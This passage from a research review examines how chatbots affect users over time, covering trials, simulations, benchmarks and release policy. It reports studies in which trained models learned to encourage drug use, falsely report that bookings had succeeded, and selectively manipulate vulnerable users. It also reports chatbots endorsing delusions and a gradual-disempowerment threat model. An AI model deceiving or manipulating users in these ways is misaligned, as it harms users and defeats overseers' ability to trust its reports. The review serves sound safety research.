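| Half the school has the chatbot: students with it | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Half the school has the chatbot: students without it | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The whole school has the chatbot | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The trial would show a loss of 6 − 2 = 4 hours, half of what students would lose if all of them had the chatbot. In other situations, a trial overstates the effect. In Leibo's restaurant example, diners with an AI assistant would get more tables than a control group, but they would be taking those tables from the control group. If everyone had an assistant, there would be no more tables than before.

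The remedy is to randomise whole groups, for example by giving the chatbot to every student in some schools and to nobody in others. This requires many more people, because students at the same school resemble one another and each additional one provides less new information. The necessary sample grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of people measured in each group and *r* is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. If *r* is 0.05 and researchers survey 200 students per school, the factor is about 11. A trial that would otherwise need 1,000 students needs 10,950, from 55 schools. If they survey only 20 per school, the factor is 1.95, and 1,950 students from 98 schools are enough. Adding schools therefore helps more than adding students.

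Researchers can also measure the spillover by giving the chatbot to no students in some schools, half the students in others and all students in the rest. Students without it in the half-and-half schools would lose two hours more than students in schools where nobody has it, and that difference is the spillover.

Comparing groups of schools or towns is reliable only to the extent that the groups are separate. Students have friends at other schools, and anyone can open a chatbot at home. Retraining also links the groups, because text from all of them goes into the same system. To test the effect of retraining, a company would have to keep several copies of the system and train each one only on text from its own group.

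### Simulated societies

Nobody can run a decade-long randomised trial on whole countries, so some researchers simulate societies instead. In older simulations, artificial people follow numerical rules, while in newer ones, language models play the people and talk to one another in ordinary sentences.

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 to 200 LLM agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents picked a name from the same list without seeing each other's choice, and scored if the names matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, but whole groups still settled on one name. They settled on some names more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference. A small number of agents that stuck to a different name could sometimes overturn the convention.

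Tests of a single agent would have missed these preferences. The result matters in its own right if language models increasingly deal with one another on people's behalf. It is much weaker evidence about human society, because groups of language models and groups of people can behave differently. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) cites a benchmark of human discussions on more than a hundred topics, in which groups of role-playing language models converged more than the human groups did. A simulation whose agents already tend to agree is a poor way to test whether chatbots make people more alike.

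*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) fits classical opinion models to discussions among language models. To check whether people's opinions change in similar ways, researchers could fit the same opinion models to human discussions of the same topics and compare, for example, how much weight people and language models give to their original opinions.

Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026), in *Social Physics*, warn that a simulation can fit the data and still have the wrong mechanism, because many different settings can reproduce the same overall pattern. They call for evidence about individual behaviour, tests on new data, comparisons between models and tests of interventions. For a simulated school with chatbots, researchers could first check that the artificial students change their minds about as much as real ones do in a short experiment. Then, before running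 a trial that randomises whole schools, they could publish a prediction of its results. The prediction should stay about the same when a different language model plays the students. It should also be more accurate than the prediction from a simple numerical rule, since otherwise the language models add expense without improving accuracy.

Short experiments alone cannot validate predictions about effects over years, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the link between the two as an open question. The paper also describes experiments that put people and simple bots in the same group. In one, a few bots that behaved randomly helped people coordinate. Such experiments are smaller than simulated societies, but they show how real people respond.

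### Gradual disempowerment

The largest claim about AI's effects on society comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system planning to seize power. In outline:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy.
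2. These systems also serve people because they depend on human work and thought. A state that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to take their interests into account.
3. If AI does the work better or more cheaply, people lose wages, bargaining power and influence over decisions. Firms and governments that keep humans in charge fall behind those that don't.
4. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing politics and public opinion.
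5. People could eventually become unable to influence what happens to them, or even to meet their basic needs.

Much depends on whether voting and law still work once the economy and the state no longer need people's labour. Kulveit and colleagues accept that citizens could live on returns from capital or on government payments, and a sceptic would add that voters could protect those payments. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that companies would use their growing wealth to turn policy and opinion in their favour. Labour's share of the American economy has stayed near 60% for over a century despite new technology, which gives the sceptic some support. Kulveit and colleagues respond that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work.

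Researchers could measure some of these claims now:

| Claim | Possible measurement | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The economy needs less human work | Labour's share of national income | It can also fall for other reasons, such as weaker competition between firms |
| The economy serves consumers less | Consumer spending as a share of the economy (about 70% in the US) | A temporary building boom lowers it too |
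| Organisations hand decisions to AI | Share of hiring and investment decisions that no person reviews | A person who approves everything still counts as a reviewer |
| States depend less on their citizens | Share of tax revenue that comes from wages, and how often policy follows majority opinion | Other political changes affect both |
| Losses spread between systems | Whether a fall in labour's share comes before a fall in political influence | There are few countries, and they change slowly |

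Total income would be a misleading measure of people's influence over the economy. Kulveit and colleagues describe a *relative* disempowerment in which people grow richer but make a smaller share of economic decisions, so growth and living standards could look excellent throughout.

No measurement today can establish that a loss of human influence will be permanent or lead to extinction. Researchers could test reversibility on a small scale by asking hospitals or public offices to work without AI for a week. If they could no longer function without it, that would be early evidence that handing over decisions is hard to undo, though only weak evidence about a whole civilisation.

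Some narrower political effects would be easier to detect. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) discusses risks that do not require AI to replace human labour. One example is a public consultation in which officials take a detailed, well-written comment as a sign that its author cares about the issue. When chatbots help everyone write, that sign is no longer reliable. Inspecting the comments one by one would not reveal the problem, because each is harmless and comes from a real citizen. Researchers could record how long the agency takes to process the comments, and compare the opinions in them with a representative survey, before and after chatbots became common. If the gap between comments and survey widened, officials would be getting a less accurate picture of what the public wants.

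## Testing models on simulated users before release

Most evidence so far comes from people who had already used a chatbot, so researchers could measure any harm only after it had happened. Simulated users let a developer look for problems before release. They are cheap, and they let researchers study situations that would be unethical to create with real people, such as a suicidal person talking to a chatbot that might encourage suicide.

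### From a persona to a score

A full simulation of long-term use would have six steps:

1. Write a persona and a starting state. The persona might be a retired widower of 58, and the state a loneliness of 6 out of 10 and two phone calls a week with his daughter.
2. Instruct a language model to play this person. It sees the persona, while the chatbot under test sees only the messages.
3. Run one conversation. Then save what each side would remember, move the date forward by three days and let something happen in between, such as a cancelled visit.
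4. Repeat this for as many sessions as needed, updating the state after each one.
5. Score both sides. A judge, usually another language model, rates the chatbot's replies for encouraging dependence and the user's messages for loneliness.
6. Do all of this many times with each chatbot, and again with a control persona who has the same life but wants only practical help.

Most published tests skip steps 3 and 4 and simulate a single conversation. According to Mitchell and colleagues, current simulators cover a few sessions at most. Researchers also produce the user's side of the conversation in different ways:

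| Method | Advantage | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A language model plays the user and reacts to every reply | The chatbot can influence the user | Each chatbot ends up in a different conversation |
| Every chatbot receives the same script | Direct comparison | The user ignores even good advice |
| Every chatbot continues the same earlier conversation | Direct comparison, and the history can come from a real person | It tests only the next reply |

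### Two copies of one model

Dohnány and colleagues used the first method to reproduce their feedback loop. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played an employee whose team had gone to lunch without them, and the researchers varied how paranoid the employee was at the start. A second copy played the chatbot, with instructions for one of six personalities that ranged from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. The team ran ten conversations for each pairing of starting paranoia and chatbot personality, for a total of 300, each ten turns long.

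Each side's paranoia predicted how paranoid the other's next message would be, even after adjusting for the other's own earlier level. The coefficient was 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user. Multiplied together, these coefficients imply that an extra point of paranoia from the user added about 0.17 points to the user's next message through the chatbot's reply, on top of what the user carried over directly.

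The first coefficient is more informative than the second. It describes how a real chatbot model responds to a paranoid message, although the team had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. The second describes only how GPT-4o-mini imitates a person, and Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users reveal little about human thinking. Two copies of one model may also converge for reasons unrelated to psychology, such as their tendency to stay consistent with earlier text.

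### The same history for every model

In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) used the same conversation to test every model. A researcher chatted with GPT-5.0 for 116 turns as "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken a name and claimed to be conscious. The team then gave this conversation to five other models as if it were their own, and added a new message in which Lee proposed, for example, to stop his medication or cut off his family. In each test, the model saw no history, the first 50 turns or all 116. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as suggesting outside help.

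Without any history, GPT-4o had an average risk score of 0.77 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.33. With 50 turns of history, they scored 1.50 and 0.04, more than triple the original gap. GPT-4o reached 2.12 with the whole conversation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer with more history, and GPT-5.2 sometimes cited Lee's earlier messages as a reason for concern. A test without history would therefore have underestimated both the danger of GPT-4o and the safety of the other two models. It would have been enough to show the risk of Grok 4.1 Fast, which scored 1.65 with no history.

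The conversation became more extreme as it grew longer, so the study cannot separate the effect of length from that of content. The safer models also had to continue a conversation that they might never have produced themselves. The raters did not know which model had written a reply, but they knew how much of the conversation the model had been given. The study used only one simulated user, Lee, and collected a single reply to most of his messages.

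In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. The messages come from a scripted user who is stressed and short of sleep, and who gradually becomes psychotic. Claude Haiku 4.5 first described the situation in clinical terms on day 3 and GPT-4o on day 22, while four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never did. GPT-5.1 Instant did so on day 7 but never advised the user to take a break from the chatbot, so a model can recognise a crisis without acting on it. An early reaction is not always better, and Sterna and colleagues consider Haiku's premature. The scripted user gets worse whatever the chatbot writes, so the test cannot show which reaction would have helped.

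*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used chat logs from real users instead of simulating them. The researchers took 589 excerpts, mostly about 20 messages long, from the logs of 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, and had newer models write the chatbot's next reply after each excerpt. The table gives the share of replies with delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, and the share with relational behaviour, such as expressing romantic interest.

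| | Delusional | Relational |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original replies, mostly by GPT-4o | 86.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 7.1% |

The first two rows differ mainly because the team had deliberately picked conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly, and the same model behaved badly less often when it answered again. A fair estimate of OpenAI's progress therefore starts from about 50% rather than 86%, and the improvement is still large. A model can score low in one category and still be unsafe. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had a delusional score of about 13%, but it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5% of the replies where this was tested, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4.

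More history worsened the results here too. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. These tests still have no feedback loop, because the user never sees the new replies. Someone whose chatbot had disagreed on the first day might have written different messages on the second.

### A benchmark for attachment

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots encourage a user's growing attachment, using simulated users who react to the chatbot's replies. Claude Sonnet 4 played a student, a writer, a lawyer and a recently widowed retiree, who each began with an ordinary request or small talk. In four versions, the user then increasingly treated the chatbot as human, expressed affection for it, handed it decisions, or did all three. In a control version, the user did none of these. The study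 tested eight models that were free to the public in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5. The team ran five conversations of up to 12 turns for each combination of model, character and version, for a total of 800.

Six of the eight models, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, reinforced attachment significantly more when the user escalated in every way than in the control version. Models from the same company behaved more alike than models from different companies. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that training choices matter more than model size, though they tested only two models from each company.

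A second judge, GPT-5.2, scored the same replies, and its scores led to the opposite conclusion in 10 of 24 planned comparisons. In seven of these, the effect reversed direction. Yet the rank correlation between the judges' overall scores was 0.80, which researchers would normally accept as good agreement.

The correlation between the two judges was high mainly because the models differed so much. If one model scores about 0.3 out of 3 and another about 2, both judges will nearly always rate the second as worse, which produces a high correlation. But they may still disagree about whether the first model's score rises or falls when the user escalates. Within a single model, the average correlation was only 0.47. Both judges ranked the eight models in the same order, so Singh and colleagues trust the order more than the size of any effect.

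### How simulated people differ from real ones

Simulated users often get worse because their instructions require it. In CoMPASS, the user had to keep escalating even when the chatbot pushed back. Spiral-Bench, a test of delusional conversations described in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), uses a simulated person instructed to be open-minded, curious and suggestible. Such instructions are reasonable for a stress test, but how quickly these users adopt a delusion is not evidence of how quickly people do.

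Without such instructions, language models tend to agree too readily, as they did when they played groups of people in discussions. They may also stay in conversations that real users would leave. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites a paper that compares simulations with real purchases and whose title begins "Simulated customers never walk away". A simulation in which nobody leaves will overstate exposure, because real people can close a chatbot they dislike.

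In long simulations, the number of ways a life can develop grows with every session, and Mitchell and colleagues report that simulators then start to produce unrealistic situations. Personas can also turn into stereotypes. If a model treats every 58-year-old widower as desperate for company, simulating a thousand of them provides little more information than simulating one. Smaller models may break character, as they tended to do in pilot tests for CoMPASS.

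Nothing happens to a simulated person between sessions unless the developer writes it in. Real people change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, as the students on the Flourish waiting list did. A developer can add random events, such as a new job or an illness, but then has to decide how often they occur and how much they matter. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional companionship, lists its single-session design as a limitation because deep trust may need more than one session to develop.

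A judge can share the faults of the model it is judging. If both come from the same company and were trained on similar data, the judge may treat a flattering reply as normal. In CoMPASS, one judge was also the model that played the user, so the same mistake about how emotionally attached people talk could affect both the conversation and its score. *CompanionBench* warns that barring judges from scoring their own company's models removes favouritism but leaves different models facing panels of different strictness. Having people score a random sample of the same replies would reveal both problems.

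Finally, a simulator cannot show a harm that is absent from its training data. Language models can simulate someone with delusions because people have written a lot about delusions. But few people write about losing small occasions for contact, such as asking a relative for a recipe, so simulated users might never show this loss.

### Checking a simulation against a human trial

Researchers can find out how serious these faults are by repeating a completed human trial in simulation. The four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots by Kirk and colleagues would suit this well, because they measured effects in every session and used an open model that others can run. The simulated participants would get the same ages and starting scores as the real ones, the same chatbots and the same questionnaires. The researchers would write all the instructions in advance, since they could otherwise adjust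 them until the results matched. They would then compare:

| | Result in people | The simulation fails if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction | Warm chatbots are more engaging at first | Cold ones are more engaging |
| Size | The first gap is 11 points out of 100 | The gap is, say, 30 points |
| Time course | The gap shrinks to 4 points by session 20 | The gap stays the same or grows |
| Lack of an effect | Warmth makes no clear difference to emotional health after four weeks | It clearly improves or harms health |

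The last row matters because a simulated user who reacts strongly to everything could easily pass the first test. The language model must also have finished training before the trial's results appeared. Otherwise it may repeat results from its training data.

Simulating more people does not correct a simulator that has failed testing. With 100,000 simulated people split equally between two groups, the random error in the difference between the groups is only about 0.006 standard deviations. But if the simulator exaggerates the effect by 0.2 standard deviations, the estimate will be off by that amount even though it looks very precise.

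Simulated answers can also look like human ones and still give the wrong effect. Suppose people's average loneliness is 5 out of 10 with either of two chatbots. A simulator that gives 4 for one and 6 for the other has the right overall average but shows a 2-point effect that doesn't exist. This can happen when the chatbot's replies change who the simulated person is. A very affectionate reply may lead the language model to simulate someone lonely, since lonely people appear more often in conversations of that kind. Random assignment prevents this in a human trial, where a participant's past stays the same whatever the chatbot writes.

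A simulation that passes has matched only one trial, possibly by luck. The next step would be to have it predict the results of a different one, such as the three-week trial of sycophantic advice by Ibrahim and colleagues. A good simulation of that trial should show a weaker preference for confiding in people, but no drop in the time spent with them. If it succeeds again, researchers would have some reason to trust its predictions for similar chatbots over similar periods, but little reason to trust a five-year prediction, because no human trial has lasted that long.

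Singh and colleagues describe AnthroBench, which tests chatbots for human-like behaviour over five turns. Its developers checked its measurements in a study with 1,101 people. That study supports the scores AnthroBench gives chatbots, but it does not show that simulation can predict how months of use would affect a person. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* examines one reaction, pushback. It cites an attempt to replicate human-subject studies with language models, and a study that describes simulated users as "unreliable proxies for human users" in tests of AI agents. Language models labelled the stances and reactions in the paper, so a comparison of this kind also needs human coders.

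### Rankings, failures and rates of harm

A simulation can rank models correctly even if its users are unrealistic, provided that they are unrealistic in the same way for every model. Researchers can check a ranking by changing the judge, as in CoMPASS, and by changing the model that plays the user. A ranking also depends on what the test measures. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores sycophancy separately from whether the chatbot acknowledges the user's feelings. Over ten-turn conversations, the eight models tended to give in to the user, but when instructed to put accuracy first, they became cold and dismissive. A test that scored only sycophancy would have counted this change as an improvement.

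Finding failures requires even less realism, because one bad reply to a plausible message shows that a model can produce it. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), every model did badly when a user asked for help founding a commune that was really a cult. A developer can fix such a weakness without knowing how common these requests are. Matched conversations can also help locate the cause of a failure. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared equally distressed simulated users with and without delusions. Models detected distress about equally well in both groups, but some smaller open models intervened far less often when the user was delusional. Training those models to detect distress better would therefore not fix the problem.

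Failure rates in these tests don't measure how often models harm people. Developers often choose scenarios because they are difficult. For FIGS, the team built two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept one that a particular DeepSeek model failed. If that model had an independent 30% chance of failing each version, it would fail 51% (1 − 0.7²) of the scenarios kept. This selection makes the test better at distinguishing between models, but it inflates the failure rate.

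Even an accurate failure rate from simulation is not enough to estimate how many users a chatbot will harm. Suppose a chatbot encourages dependence in 40% of simulated conversations with a lonely person, and each real user has one conversation. If 1 user in 100 resembles that person and 1 in 10 of the conversations that encourage dependence does lasting damage, the chatbot harms 400 of every million users. If those two figures are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, it harms four. The simulation provides only the 40%, and the other two figures have to come from studies of real people.

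## Using long-term measurements in training and release decisions

A developer who knows how a chatbot changes its users can reward or penalise that change in training, refuse to release a model that causes too much of it, or monitor users after release and alter the model. Training is the hardest of these to get right, because it reinforces any behaviour that improves the measured result, including behaviour that nobody intended.

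### Rewarding satisfaction over a longer period

Since early satisfaction is a poor guide to long-term effects, developers might instead train a chatbot on satisfaction over several weeks. Suppose users rate two systems every week. They give System A a 1 each time. They give System B a 0.8 in the first week, but it changes what they want, and from then on they give it a 1.5.

| Training period | Total for A | Total for B | Training picks |
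| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One week | 1 | 0.8 | A |
| Two weeks | 2 | 2.3 | B |
| Four weeks | 4 | 5.3 | B |

The later ratings are sincere, since B's users like it more by then. But they would be the same whether B had taught those users to enjoy difficult books or to need constant reassurance.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this problem mathematically. In the standard description of a system that learns from rewards, one fixed function *R* gives the reward for each action. In theirs, the function depends on the person's state of mind *θ*, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the system's actions can alter. Training on satisfaction at each moment then maximises the sum

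*R*(*a*₀; *θ*₀) + *R*(*a*₁; *θ*₁) + *R*(*a*₂; *θ*₂) + …

where *a* is the system's action at each step. The system can increase this sum by serving the person better or by changing *θ* so that the person is easier to please. In one example, a man called Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so showing him one costs 100 points. It also turns him into a believer, who values each further one at 100 points. If training covers three steps or more, the best strategy is to convert him.

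Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simplified case with two possible states of mind and a change that cannot be undone. If the changed person gives higher average rewards in the long run than the unchanged person ever would, then every optimal strategy over a long enough period changes the person. Lower rewards at the start affect only how long the period has to be. If B needed ten weeks at 0.8 to change its users, it would fall 2 points behind A and take four more weeks to catch up, so training over 15 weeks would still select B.

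A longer training period can also help. Suppose that System C uses clickbait, which earns 1.2 in the first week and 0.7 in each later week, because users are disappointed. Training over one week favors C over A, but training over four weeks favors A, by 4 to 3.3. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer training periods partly to avoid clickbait. A longer period therefore discourages influence that users come to dislike, but it encourages influence that they come to like, whether or not it is good for them.

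### Training on thumbs-up ratings

The theorem concerns optimal strategies, which real training may never find. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested which strategies training finds in practice. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, answer simulated users who gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. They then trained the model to make approved replies more likely and rejected ones less likely, and repeated the process with each updated model.

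In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approved when it encouraged them to give in. In another, a chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, but users could not see that the tool had failed. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, also learned harmful behaviour.

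The team then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. Descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average across all users would barely show this, because a chatbot that encouraged harm in 90% of its conversations with such users would do so in only 1.8% of all conversations. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

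Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which made the problem harder to detect. The team also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This worked better. The booking model stopped lying, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

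Williams and colleagues designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable, so their experiments show what training on such feedback can do, but not how many real users give it. The experiments also don't confirm the prediction about longer periods. Most of the training covered only one or two exchanges. When the team extended the conversations to as many as ten exchanges, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

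The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues showed that short-term approval also overstates how much people will like warm chatbots later. The same team found that, among models released between 2023 and 2025, warmth rose by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. Training on short-term approval could have caused this trend, though companies may also have made their chatbots warmer on purpose.

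### Which version of the user should judge?

If satisfaction at each moment is the wrong target, developers need another. One way to find one is to ask whose judgement of the system should count. Suppose that B's users, as they were at the start, would have rated it 0.8 in every week, and that the same users at the end would give all four weeks 1.5. The totals then depend on who judges:

| Who judges | A | B | Main problem |
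| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user as they are each week | 4 | 5.3 | Rewards making users easier to please |
| The user as they are at the end | 4 | 6 | Ignores any objections the user had earlier |
| The user as they were at the start | 4 | 3.2 | Holds users to views they might outgrow |

Carroll and colleagues liken common methods of training chatbots to the case in the second row of the table, because people judge a reply after reading it, and by then it may already have flattered or misled them.

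Judging by the user's original preferences can harm the user, although it looks safer and selects A in this example. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot for someone who at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on those preferences would encourage the patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Satisfying original preferences can also make a person miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him to become a poet and remain one.

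Carroll and colleagues examined eight such targets and found a serious flaw in each. One uses the preferences a person would have developed without the AI, which rules out helping people develop better ones. Another forbids the system from influencing preferences at all, which may leave it with nothing useful to do. The most cautious allows a system only if every version of the user would prefer it to having no system. This protects Bob, whose original self objects to conspiracy theories. But if Bob had believed in them from the start, his original self might object to any attempt to change his mind, and the rule would forbid that too.

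No formula based on ratings alone can solve this problem. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics of Bob's example could also describe influence that seems desirable. A tutor who gets a reluctant student to enjoy algebra might receive the same ratings as System B. Somebody therefore has to decide which changes in a person are bad. A company that profits from frequent use has a conflict of interest, and by the time users judge a change, it may already have affected their judgement.

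Researchers who advocate *positive alignment*, which means designing AI to help people flourish as well as to avoid harm, can reply that there are better standards than approval. Mitchell and colleagues want long-term well-being to guide model development, and they list scales that measure purpose and personal growth as well as pleasure. The tutor's student should score higher on these scales than a user who has come to need reassurance.

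This reply narrows the disagreement, since few people would defend a chatbot that left its users lonelier, less capable and still wanting more of it. Harder cases remain, such as a poet who finds purpose but loses contentment. Whoever chooses a scale that adds purpose and contentment together is also deciding how much each is worth.

Users could instead say in advance how they want to change. A student might ask a chatbot to help her learn to write without it. But people change their minds about such requests. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order a burger. The assistant must then go against either her earlier request or her current one.

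Leaving the decision to the model would be risky. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but these justifications show that a model's stated concern for users' well-being is no evidence that it acts in their interest.

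### Penalising change

Once someone has decided which changes are bad, developers can subtract them from the reward:

training score = satisfaction − *λ* × unwanted change

Here *λ* sets how much satisfaction a given amount of change is worth. A single penalty also has to suit the length of training. A penalty of 1.4 points would be enough to make System B lose over four weeks, but not over a year, when B leads by 25.3 points. A penalty of more than 0.5 points for every week in which users remain changed would outweigh B's weekly advantage however long training lasted.

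A developer who penalised a model for every change in a user's preferences would also penalise it for changes caused by a divorce or a new job. Carroll and colleagues therefore define influence as a departure from how the person's preferences would have developed without the system. In practice, estimating this departure requires a control group.

*The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) applies ideas from control engineering to AI governance. It proposes both penalties of this kind and fixed limits. Enough satisfaction can outweigh any harm under a penalty, while a limit rules out every version of a model that exceeds it, however popular. Limits therefore suit severe harms better, but their reliability depends on how accurately the harm is measured.

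### When the measure becomes the target

Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking in users' messages for signs of psychological change, such as lost skill, and using them as feedback in training. They also want developers to collect preferences over longer periods. Both proposals are vulnerable to *Goodhart's law*: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If training penalises signs of loneliness in what users write, the chatbot can improve its score by steering conversations away from the subject, which would leave users as lonely as before and make their loneliness harder to detect.

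This can happen even if nobody trains on the measure. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a chatbot that all affect loneliness equally, and measures each effect with a typical error of 0.03 standard deviations. The version with the best result will on average look about 0.06 standard deviations better than it is, because the company picked the luckiest of 20 measurements.

A developer can reduce both problems by keeping some measurements out of training and selection. For example, it could train on scores from text, then test the chosen version on new users by giving them questionnaires and counting their meetings with friends. But if the developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes, the final test becomes a target too.

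### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Short-term approval has already misled a company. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that the company released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's instructions. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

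When training the update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made other changes, including to how the model used memory. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This early assessment did not come from an experiment that removed one change at a time.

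OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, but it had no release test for it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' response, which it later called "the wrong call". It has since committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user tests look good.

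In its first statement about the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in Willison, 2025). But the flattery was visible in single replies, so an ordinary test for sycophancy could have caught it. A longer study would have been needed to find out how the update affected people, because a few days of use reveal little about that.

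### Testing for emotional reliance

OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. The company is concerned about users who become attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. The test uses more than 1,000 difficult conversations, and an automated grader checks whether the model's replies follow OpenAI's policy, for example by encouraging contact with other people.

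An updated version of GPT-5 did much better than its predecessor, but how much better depends on the measure. The table's figures for the automated test come from OpenAI's addendum to the model's system card, the document in which OpenAI reports safety tests.

| Measure | Compared with | Fall in unwanted replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated test | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 95% (from 49.3% to 2.4% of replies) |
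| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5 of August 2025 | About 80% |
| Ratings by clinicians | GPT-4o | 42% |

The clinicians compared the update with a different model, so their figure does not contradict the others. But Goodhart's law is also a reason to expect the largest improvement on the automated test. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies and uses them both to train the model and to track its performance. The clinicians agreed with one another in only 71–77% of cases, so a compliance rate of almost 98% means that replies fit OpenAI's definition, not that most clinicians would approve of nearly all of them.

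None of these figures measures a change in users. A reply that suggests calling a friend passes the test whether or not the user makes the call. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.2 million of 800 million users. To find out whether better replies help these users, the company could delay the new version for a random group and survey consenting users in both groups for several months.

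### A long-term condition for release

A company could also make such a study a condition for release. But if it released a new model whenever a trial found no statistically significant harm, it would have a reason to run small trials, which are more likely to miss real harm. For example, if a model increases reliance by 0.2 standard deviations, a trial with 100 people in each group would miss the increase about 71% of the time, and the model would pass.

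A better rule requires evidence that any harm is small. The company might release the model only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase in reliance lies below 0.05 standard deviations. If the model had no effect, the trial would need about 6,300 people in each group to give it an 80% chance of passing. A trial of that size would be large for a university, but it would include only a tiny share of ChatGPT's users.

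Even this rule could miss a model that exploits a minority of users, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. If reliance rose by one standard deviation in 2% of users and stayed the same in the rest, the average would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations. To detect this, the company would have to identify vulnerable groups in advance, recruit more people from them and set a separate limit for each group.

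A four-week trial before every update would also be slow, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. The company could shorten the wait by releasing each update in stages, as with a new drug. It would start with a few thousand consenting users and expand only while the results stayed within the limit. For small updates, it could run quick tests of behaviour, and hold a full trial only if warmth or sycophancy changed noticeably.

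Official rules do not clearly require trials of this kind. Makers of the most capable models who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. The code describes this as strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour that targets large populations or powerful decision-makers. A chatbot that slowly makes its users dependent, without trying to persuade them of anything, does not fit that description well.

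### Monitoring and intervention after release

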